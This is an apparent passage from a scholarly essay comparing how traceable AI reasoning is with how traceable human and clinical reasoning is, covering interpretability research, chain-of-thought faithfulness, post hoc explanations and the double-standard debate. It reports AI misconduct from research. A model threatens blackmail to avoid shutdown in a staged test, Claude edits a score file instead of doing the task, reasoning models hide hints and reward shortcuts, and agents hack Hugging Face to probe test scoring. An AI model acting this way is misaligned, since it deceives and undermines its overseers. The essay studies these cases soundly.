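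Version changes are a more serious obstacle. A hospital that uses a company's model over the internet never has the weights, and the company may replace or retire the model before anyone complains. An adaptive system's weights might change every day. Companies can solve this by keeping copies. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

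An investigator doesn't always need an exact replay. If the company has saved the answer, the investigator can feed it back into the model one word at a time and see the score the model gave each word. The random draws no longer matter, though rounding may change the scores slightly.

With a saved AI system, an investigator can change one word of the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the two results. A doctor can't do this with a patient. She can't return his body to the state it was in before he took a tablet, measure every molecule, and watch the tablet take effect again, or find out what would have happened without it. In this respect AI is much less opaque than any medicine, including those with well-understood mechanisms.

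But a replay only provides a list of numbers. A language model that uses 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each weight for every word or piece of a word it writes. A 500-word answer has about 650 such pieces, so it takes around 130 trillion steps. Someone who read one step a second would need about four million years, and would then know what the computer did but not understand why it produced that answer. Reconstruction requires a true account that a person can understand, so researchers have to find a much shorter description of the same computation.

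### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find such descriptions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They couldn't simply label its neurons, so they used a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method builds a "replacement model" that swaps parts of the original for more readable components trained to give the same results.

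These components, called features, often correspond to something a person would recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The replacement model has 30 million of them, but few are active at once. For a given question, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the answer was produced. They then suppress or swap some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as they would expect from the graph.

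In one example, researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a total ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it didn't describe the method it had used. It described the one children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers think Claude learned to describe sums by imitating people's descriptions but developed its own way of doing them. People often misdescribe their own reasons too, so the mistake doesn't by itself set AI apart.

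The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a list of scientific references in which Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does the job they attribute to it, since the prediction is very unlikely to have changed to 1998 by chance.

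Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude answered a medical question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question hadn't mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. The pregnancy had contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had features for.

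This is roughly the kind of case explanation a doctor would want. It identifies the suspected illness and the facts that pointed to it, and the researchers tested it by intervening in the model. So people can sometimes reconstruct why a language model gave a particular answer.

The researchers say, however, that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try, and that even then they find only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They take the part of the model that moves information between words as given and don't explain it. The replacement model also doesn't match the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the differences. Claude might, for example, carry the 1 somewhere the method can't detect, in addition to the two paths the researchers found.

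The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours to understand what the method finds for a question of only tens of words, and a patient's notes can run to thousands. The pre-eclampsia case was also a textbook one. The graph was harder to read in a more complicated case, a man with possible heart failure, where Claude seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some less medically sound than others.

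### Concepts that a model doesn't write down

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a quicker method than tracing every step. They looked for concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it did.

A language model has many layers, and at each one it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every word it has read. From the list at the last layer it calculates the scores for the next word. The researchers work out how a small change in the list at an earlier layer, ℓ, would affect the list at the last layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

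Jℓ = average of (∂h_last / ∂hℓ)

The researchers multiply the current hℓ by this table to estimate the last list, then convert the estimate into scores for words in the same way the model does. The highest-scoring words are those that the numbers at layer ℓ tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging is important because it separates a general tendency to say "spider" from whatever the model is doing with spiders in one text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for this kind of table.

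Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

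The patterns that the lens finds never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal pattern for each concept into a part that the lens can detect, typically 6% to 7% of the whole, and the rest. Swapping in the detectable part of a different concept's pattern put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the rest at equal strength.

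The researchers also removed these patterns. Claude still wrote fluently and could pick facts out of a passage about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. So the lens probably gives a better view of deliberate reasoning than the small share of activity it captures would suggest.

The lens misses a lot of what the model does automatically. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the passage as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish. The model was using its information about the language in at least two ways, and someone relying on the lens would have noticed only one.

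The method can also help explain a model's behaviour. In a test designed by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never did. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it had registered the situation as staged.

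Experiments like this are more convincing than the lens's words alone. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "realistic" as it decided to do so. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an intention to make the false scores look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the word could mean other things. The lens also finds only concepts that match a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, and its results for about the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

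Anthropic was studying its own products, but it reports in its summary that Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The results are real progress, but they fall well short of fully explaining how a model produces an ordinary answer, and no one yet knows whether that will be possible.

### Can we trust the model's written reasoning?

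Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought showed what actually determined the answer, anyone could reconstruct the model's reasoning by reading it.

An AI system's account of its own reasoning sometimes seems to match what it did. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features for the step Claude described, taking the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the hinted result.

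Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model chooses B without a hint, but A when told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, the hint has probably changed its answer. An honest account of its reasoning should then mention the professor. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in a file and answers said to have been obtained without permission. They also accounted for answers that would have changed anyway.

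When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The rates were lower, 20% and 29%, for hints that it would be improper to use. Both models were also less likely to mention hints on harder questions, which is worrying because people most need an explanation when they can't check the answer themselves. Claude's misleading explanations, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it.

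In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where an unintended shortcut earned full marks. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results show that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, but not that it is usually worthless. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, whereas it may be unable to solve a long problem unless it writes out the steps. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task required written steps. The two models Chen and colleagues tested are also old by now, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

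Developers therefore measure how useful written reasoning is for each model. In September 2026 OpenAI reported on the "monitorability" of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning how well someone can tell what the model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

Investigators already depend on an AI system's written reasoning when something goes wrong. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

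METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) based this account on what the agents did, what they wrote as they reasoned, and what they told one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A historian works out the motives of conspirators in much the same way, by comparing their actions with their diaries and letters.

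Given Chen and colleagues' results, the written reasoning may have left out some of what drove the agents. The messages are probably better evidence, because other agents acted on them. When actions, reasoning and messages all point to the same motive, the conclusion is fairly well supported, but METR was right to say only that this "seemed" to be the motive. The motive also accounts only for the attack as a whole and doesn't explain why about 700 of the agents joined in and about 500 did not.

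### Explanations from a second program

Most hospital systems don't write out any reasoning, so developers often add a second program that produces a post hoc explanation. One common type is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. Korot and colleagues used saliency maps for the retinal network.

Another type divides an output among the facts that led to it. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a game. Suppose a system gives the average patient a 10% risk of a stroke and gives Anna 30%. Her age alone would raise the average from 10% to 16%, and her blood pressure alone would raise it to 14%. The method considers both orders in which it could add the two facts and takes the average:

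age = ½ × [(16 − 10) + (30 − 14)] = 11 points

blood pressure = ½ × [(14 − 10) + (30 − 16)] = 9 points

The two contributions add up to the 20 points that separate Anna from the average patient. Her doctor can tell her that her age and blood pressure mattered about equally.

The main objection is that such explanations only approximate what the system did. In this example, half of Anna's extra risk comes from the combination of age and high blood pressure, but the explanation doesn't show this. A different system that just added 11 points for her age and 9 for her blood pressure would get the same explanation. But for someone of Anna's age whose blood pressure the doctor doesn't know, the first system would give a risk of 16% and the second 21%.

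Rudin, who defends readable models, argues that every after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the system perfectly, it would be the same as the system, and nobody would need the original. She also argues that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. A map might highlight the same spot on a skin lesion whether the network had classed the lesion as malignant or benign.

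In their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Their best evidence comes from a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

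They also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. Someone who can do this understands something about the system, even if the explanation is false in detail. Scientists often learn from simplified models that are literally false, and a doctor might learn from a simplified account of an AI system in the same way.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced sensible-looking explanations even for untrained networks, whose outputs were meaningless. In other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's advice without checking it, or reduced the combined accuracy of the people and the system. Hatherley and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks, for example by making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the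 system's. They recommend combining explanations with information about the system's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses.

Their case is convincing as far as it goes, but an explanation can improve decisions without being a true account of a particular decision. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal, saying there is no money. That is true and justifies the refusal, but his actual reason is that the change would threaten his own position. People who believe him will wrongly expect him to agree once there is money. Similarly, a patient whose hospital has given her a plausible but false explanation may work hard to change the fact it mentions, and the system may still turn her down.

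This objection is weaker for explanations that someone has tested by changing the input and running the system again. Many post hoc methods work by measuring how the system responds to changes, so their explanations can be incomplete but still related to what the system did. Hatherley and colleagues therefore go too far when they say at one point that any match between a post hoc explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance.

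### How doctors explain a single case

Doctors have their own way of explaining individual cases without knowing the mechanism. In 1981 Claudio Naranjo and his colleagues in Toronto published a list of ten questions that doctors still use to judge whether a drug caused a patient's bad reaction. Each answer adds or subtracts points, and a question that nobody can answer scores zero.

Suppose a woman's hands begin to shake after she starts taking lithium. The shaking stops when her doctor takes her off the drug and returns when he puts her back on it. He has ruled out other likely causes, such as an overactive thyroid, and the level of lithium in her blood is normal.

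| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it begin after she took the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when she started again? | Yes | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it by itself? | No | +2 |
| Did it return when she took a placebo? | Not tried | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in her blood? | No | 0 |
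| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | Not tried | 0 |
| Has she reacted like this to the same or a similar drug before? | No | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | Yes, the doctor saw it | +1 |
| Total | | 9 |

A score of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction. A score of 5 to 8 means "probably", 1 to 4 means "possibly", and anything lower is doubtful. If the doctor had not given her lithium again, the total would be 7. If she also had an overactive thyroid that could explain the shaking, it would fall to 4.

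The scale makes doctors more consistent. When Naranjo's team judged 63 cases, pairs of assessors agreed 38% to 63% of the time without it and 83% to 92% of the time with it. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, and the points it assigns are a matter of convention.

None of the ten questions is about how lithium makes hands shake. The scale can therefore show that lithium was responsible without showing what happened in this woman's nerves, or why another patient on the same dose has steady hands. So doctors can't justify demanding a complete chain of events from an AI system by saying that medicine always supplies one.

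An investigator can apply the same reasoning to an AI system, and in some ways more easily. Suppose the pneumonia network from the 1990s estimates a man's risk of dying at 4%. The investigator deletes his asthma from the record, runs the network again and gets 9%. She restores it and gets 4% again. She can repeat this as often as she likes without harming anyone, and nothing else in the record changes between tests. A doctor who gives lithium a second time has to hope that the patient's illness, diet and other medicines have stayed much the same.

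But she has to think of testing asthma, or else try every fact in turn. With 40 yes-or-no facts, that takes only 40 tests, but if the answer depends on combinations of facts, there are about a trillion possibilities. With a photograph, she usually learns nothing by changing one pixel at a time, so she first needs some idea of which parts of the picture belong together.

Deleting a fact can also mislead her. If either of two facts would have been enough to make the network rate the man as low risk, deleting only one won't change the result, and she may wrongly conclude that it played no part. Doctors can make the same mistake when a patient takes lithium and another drug that also causes shaking. If they withdraw only the lithium and the shaking continues, they may wrongly conclude that lithium wasn't contributing to it.

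## Is human reasoning any easier to trace?

If a doctor had sent the pneumonia patient home, an investigator couldn't rerun the doctor's decision without the patient's asthma, but she could ask him why, and he would probably have an answer. People who think AI is special because nobody can recover its reasoning usually assume that such answers are true. Psychologists have tested this assumption, with mixed results.

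### Stockings, detergent and swinging cords

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

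In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the pairs doubled the share of answers that the researchers were hoping for, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

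Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew from other trials didn't help. All of them credited the twirling weight instead of the swinging cord.

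Nisbett and Wilson argue that people work out a plausible cause for their judgements, much as a stranger might, rather than observing the actual cause. In a study of 152 students, some read a passage from a novel that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read the passage without it. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional effect, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost the same pattern of answers, so those who had read it seem to have been guessing too.

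The researchers admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Even so, a handful of small studies of trivial judgements can't show how often a doctor is wrong about why he sent a patient home.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tests the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and thought the last one felt softest, but not know why it felt softest. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reconstruct the decision, because her account leaves out something that helped to produce it.

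### Switched photographs

These experiments mostly reveal mistakes at the level of the group. One student in ten would have said "Tide" without the word pairs, so nobody can tell whether a particular student's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistakes in an individual's explanation.

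An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said later that they had noticed. Having unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces didn't help much.

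Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some must have been invented, because they mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the face the person had really chosen, so part of the original reason sometimes remained.

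Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later experiments in which many people still missed such switches when researchers took account of attention, engagement and social pressure. When researchers switched jams and teas, tasters detected no more than a third of the switches.

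People's ordinary explanations may still be true, since nobody normally swaps their choices. But a person can give a false explanation as fluently and confidently as a true one, so a doctor's confidence in his own explanation is weak evidence that it's correct.

### When people get it right

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, famous as it was. The best recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. Nine features described each home, including its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the standard model of such choices, a person adds up the features according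 to how much she cares about each:

value of a home = w₁ × size + w₂ × kitchen + w₃ × traffic + …

The researchers estimated each person's weights from her choices, allowing for people who took shortcuts such as considering only one feature. They compared these weights with the ones she reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. For choices between films it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of about 0.44.

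Morris and colleagues also tested whether people were just guessing from their own behaviour. They showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accurate guesses about the weights. The strangers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people probably know something about their choices that an observer can't see.

However, the researchers made the task easier by telling participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and then asking them about a short list of features they had been looking at. Nobody had to discover an influence like the position of the stockings. Even so, only 35% to 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, though guessing would have given about 17%.

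Individuals also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, explained the variation, so a patient has no obvious way to tell whether her doctor is good at explaining his own reasoning.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be accurate when the real causes are noticeable and plausible. A doctor can probably report that he considered a patient's age and breathing, but he may not realise that a similar patient who did well last week also influenced him.

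### Doctors and simple rules

London uses the opacity of clinical judgement to support his comparison between AI and medicine. Patients often differ from the people in trials, so a psychiatrist considering lithium for an elderly woman with several other illnesses has to combine facts in a way that no trial has tested. London points out that it may be unclear what information the psychiatrist is using, whether her way of weighing it is sound, and whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. The associations she relies on are in her brain, where other people can't examine them.

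Her judgement may not be especially accurate either. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London cites decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. He says professionals nevertheless overestimate their own ability and undervalue the algorithms.

These algorithms can be very simple. A score called CURB-65, for example, gives a pneumonia patient one point for each of five things: confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. A higher score makes a stronger case for admitting the patient to hospital. One advantage of such a rule is that two patients with the same five facts get the same score, even when the doctor is tired.

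London describes modern AI systems as more powerful descendants of the tools that Meehl studied. But anyone can check a CURB-65 score in a minute and see where each point came from. The success of simple rules is therefore a good reason to distrust unaided clinical judgement, but little reason to prefer an opaque network to a readable model.

### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), John Zerilli and three colleagues at the University of Otago argue that people demand more transparency from AI than human beings can provide. A bank manager can say why he refused a loan, but he may not know how much the applicant's clothes affected his decision. Nobody expects him to describe what happened in his brain, and he couldn't if asked.

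We ask people for reasons to judge whether what they did was justified, and Zerilli and colleagues think a few sentences about the main considerations are normally enough for that. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone takes this stance when she says that a chess program moved its queen because it wanted to protect a rook. Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations of AI decisions. For a system that estimates a driver's risk of an accident, it might be enough to know how much his age, experience and night-time trips affected the estimate.

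Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This version is blunter than the original argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who support a right to an explanation and object mainly to demands to see a system's inner workings.

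The experiments give the first premise some support, though Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people have a kind of access to their own reasons that researchers have to work hard to get for a neural network. The second premise is weaker. People may accept doctors and judges whose reasoning they can't trace only because they have no alternative, just as a town might keep using old bridges it can't inspect but still require inspection hatches on a new one.

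People may also not realise how opaque doctors and judges are. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans make decisions. If that is right, it would explain the double standard but not justify it.

### A defence of the double standard

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend higher standards for AI in at least two situations. The first is when an explanation in terms of beliefs misses what went wrong. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stabilizing system, which pushed the nose down. In a sense, the system "believed" the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily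 on one sensor.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people sometimes need this kind of explanation too. If a man shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, explaining this by his beliefs and desires would be misleading. But we often can't trace human behaviour to the design of the brain, and can't easily rewire a brain if we do, whereas we can study and change an algorithm. They argue that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do, so we should hold algorithms to a higher standard unless there is a good reason not to, such as the loss of an important breakthrough.

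The crash shows why the details of a design can matter, but the aircraft's system is an easy case because investigators could find the engineers' decision to rely on one sensor. Nobody chose the weights of the retinal network, so a complete description of its design might not explain its mistakes.

The second situation is closer to this problem. Suppose a network that recognises dogs depends on a quantity such as

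x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. The quantity may help to identify dogs without corresponding to anything a person has a word for, such as an ear or a tail. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system like this a "proper" black box. We can't explain its answer by its beliefs because we don't know what the beliefs would be about, so they say we have to fall back on its design.

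This is a good objection to the claim that AI can always give the sorts of reasons people give. It is less clear that the design would be a useful substitute, since the formula above is part of it and explains very little to a human reader. Researchers also have to find out whether a given network is a proper black box. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern for "spider" inside Claude that nobody could have seen by looking at the weights.

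### Questions, shared background and blame

Defenders of human decision-makers often reply that people can answer questions. Zerilli and colleagues quote Brent Mittelstadt and his colleagues, who wrote that human decision-makers can in principle "articulate their rationale when queried". This is partly a point about tracing, because further questions can expose a contradiction or bring out a fact the person forgot to mention. For example, a doctor who says he sent a man home because his breathing was normal has to explain why he admitted a woman whose breathing was just as good.

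But questions don't reliably uncover a cause that the person never noticed, as Maier and the stocking interviewers found. An investigator can apply the same test more rigorously to an AI system by changing one fact and running the system again. She can also question a language model, but its written reasoning, like a person's explanation, can leave out what mattered. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) investigates whether such models can describe what drives their decisions.

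Another purpose of questioning someone is to get him to commit to a position. If a doctor says that age was irrelevant, his colleagues can object when he relies on age next time, whether or not he was right about the first case. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fair procedures and the ability to contest a decision don't depend chiefly on seeing inside an algorithm. If they are right, people value a doctor's answers partly for reasons other than traceability.

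People also share a background with those who judge them. We know what it's like to be tired, to be in a hurry or to dislike someone, so we can often guess why a doctor made a mistake. This helps with tracing. In Morris and colleagues' study, strangers who saw only a person's choices of homes still reported weights that had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted ones, though the figure for films was only about 0.32. But a shared background can also mislead us. The students agreed about the messy crib, but they all shared the same mistaken theory.

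The background people share may matter more for predicting their mistakes than for explaining them. A hospital knows roughly when its doctors are likely to make mistakes and can plan shifts and second opinions around that. A network may fail on a photograph that looks ordinary to a specialist. This is a disadvantage of AI, but to deal with it the hospital would need to test the network on many kinds of photograph. A true account of one past error might not help much.

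Privacy is a different reason for treating people and AI differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote that human beings have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency. If a scanner could record a judge's every thought, many people would still object to making her wear it in court. A retinal network raises no such concern, so privacy could justify a double standard even if people and AI were equally easy to trace.

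The last reply is that people bear responsibility. A doctor can apologise, lose his licence or pay damages, and an AI system can't. But holding him responsible seldom involves tracing his thoughts. A court hearing a negligence claim mainly asks whether a competent doctor who knew the same facts could reasonably have sent the man home. It could ask a similar question about a hospital that relied on an AI system, or about the company that sold the system. Tracing matters when the hospital and the company blame each other, because someone then has to find out whether the fault was in the system, the information the hospital gave it, or the way the doctor used its answer.

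## Does it matter that a medicine has an effect and an AI system gives an answer?

An AI system's output, such as "low risk", is a claim about a patient. It may be false, and her doctor can believe it, doubt it or act on it. Nobody can fully explain how lithium works, but its effect on her body isn't a conclusion, so nobody has to ask how it was reached. Some philosophers think this difference undermines the comparison with medicines, because doctors owe patients reasons for decisions about their care.

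### Why this drug for this patient

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies to London's argument that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can explain. He starts from principles in the American Medical Association's code of ethics that doctors should give effective care and respect their patients' dignity and autonomy. He argues that they can do this only if they can explain their diagnoses and the treatments they recommend. When a doctor passes on the output of an opaque system, neither the doctor nor the system can explain it. Chan concludes that doctors should not ordinarily use such systems to choose diagnoses or treatments, even if the results are reliable.

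The answer depends largely on the claim that good care requires explanation. Some patients refuse to believe bad news because they know too little, and a doctor who can explain how he reached the diagnosis may persuade them to accept treatment. Patients may also be more willing to put up with a drug's unpleasant side effects if they know why they are taking it. Chan cites evidence from 1993 that patients follow their treatment better when doctors answer all their questions. He also thinks an informative answer shows respect for the person who asked.

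This evidence doesn't clearly distinguish doctors who won't answer questions from doctors who can't. One of Chan's sources reports that patients trust a doctor who admits not knowing an answer and promises to look into it more than one who brushes the question aside. A psychiatrist can admit not fully knowing how lithium works, and can presumably admit the same about an AI system.

Lithium looks like a counterexample to Chan's argument because psychiatrists can't explain how it works, but he replies that they can still explain why they chose it. A psychiatrist knows that her patient has unstable moods. She also knows roughly what sort of people took part in the lithium trials and how many improved, and she can look up the details. An opaque system may give her a recommendation and an estimated chance of success, but she can't tell which facts about the patient counted most.

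Nadia, for example, is 34, has had two episodes of mania and hopes to have a child. Her psychiatrist could choose a drug himself. He rules out valproate, a common alternative to lithium, because it can seriously harm an unborn child (lithium carries some risk too, but less). Her kidneys, which clear lithium from the blood, are healthy, and she resembles the people in the trials, so he recommends lithium.

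He could instead enter her records into an opaque system. Suppose it recommends a blood-pressure tablet and estimates a 70% chance that she will stay well for a year. He finds trials of the tablet in people with high blood pressure, but none in people with bipolar disorder.

| Question | Psychiatrist chooses lithium | Opaque system recommends the blood-pressure tablet |
|---|---|---|
| What illness does she have? | Known | Known |
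| Which facts about her favour this drug? | Known: her diagnosis, her kidneys, her wish for a child | Unknown |
| Does it help people with her illness? | Known, from trials | Unknown, apart from the system's estimate |
| What are its side effects? | Known | Known, but from people with a different illness |
| How would it steady her mood? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Will it help her? | Unknown until she tries it | Unknown until she tries it |

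Nobody can explain how either drug would steady Nadia's mood. If her psychiatrist follows the system, nobody can explain the choice of drug either.

If the system had recommended lithium, he could have looked up the lithium trials and compared Nadia with the people in them. But Chan points out that these systems are attractive partly because they may find treatments that a doctor could not have found in published trials.

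Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing the system. If patients treated on its advice stayed well more often than patients whose psychiatrists chose the treatment, Nadia's psychiatrist could tell her so, and that reason would be much like his reason for prescribing lithium. Chan objects that the support for the system's estimates would be opaque, but a trial would support its advice with evidence that doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

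Such a trial would still be a weaker guide to Nadia's treatment than the lithium trials are. Everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial takes lithium. In a trial of 500 patients, the system might recommend thirty different drugs, and only four people might get the blood-pressure tablet. The system could do well overall and still be wrong about the tablet, so her psychiatrist would have good reason to trust it in general but much weaker reason to trust this recommendation.

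### Chan's two exceptions

Chan allows doctors to use an opaque system as a "co-pilot", which means following its advice only when they can confirm it independently. He compares this to a spellchecker. Once it underlines a word, the writer can see for herself that she misspelt it. A doctor may likewise overlook a diagnosis but recognise it as correct when the system suggests it. This could help many people. Chan cites estimates that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths.

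He accepts that doctors may agree with the system too readily, and suggests that beginners shouldn't use it. An experienced doctor who disagrees with it could ask a colleague, follow their own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let her decide. Letting her decide fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because she would have to weigh a recommendation that nobody can explain.

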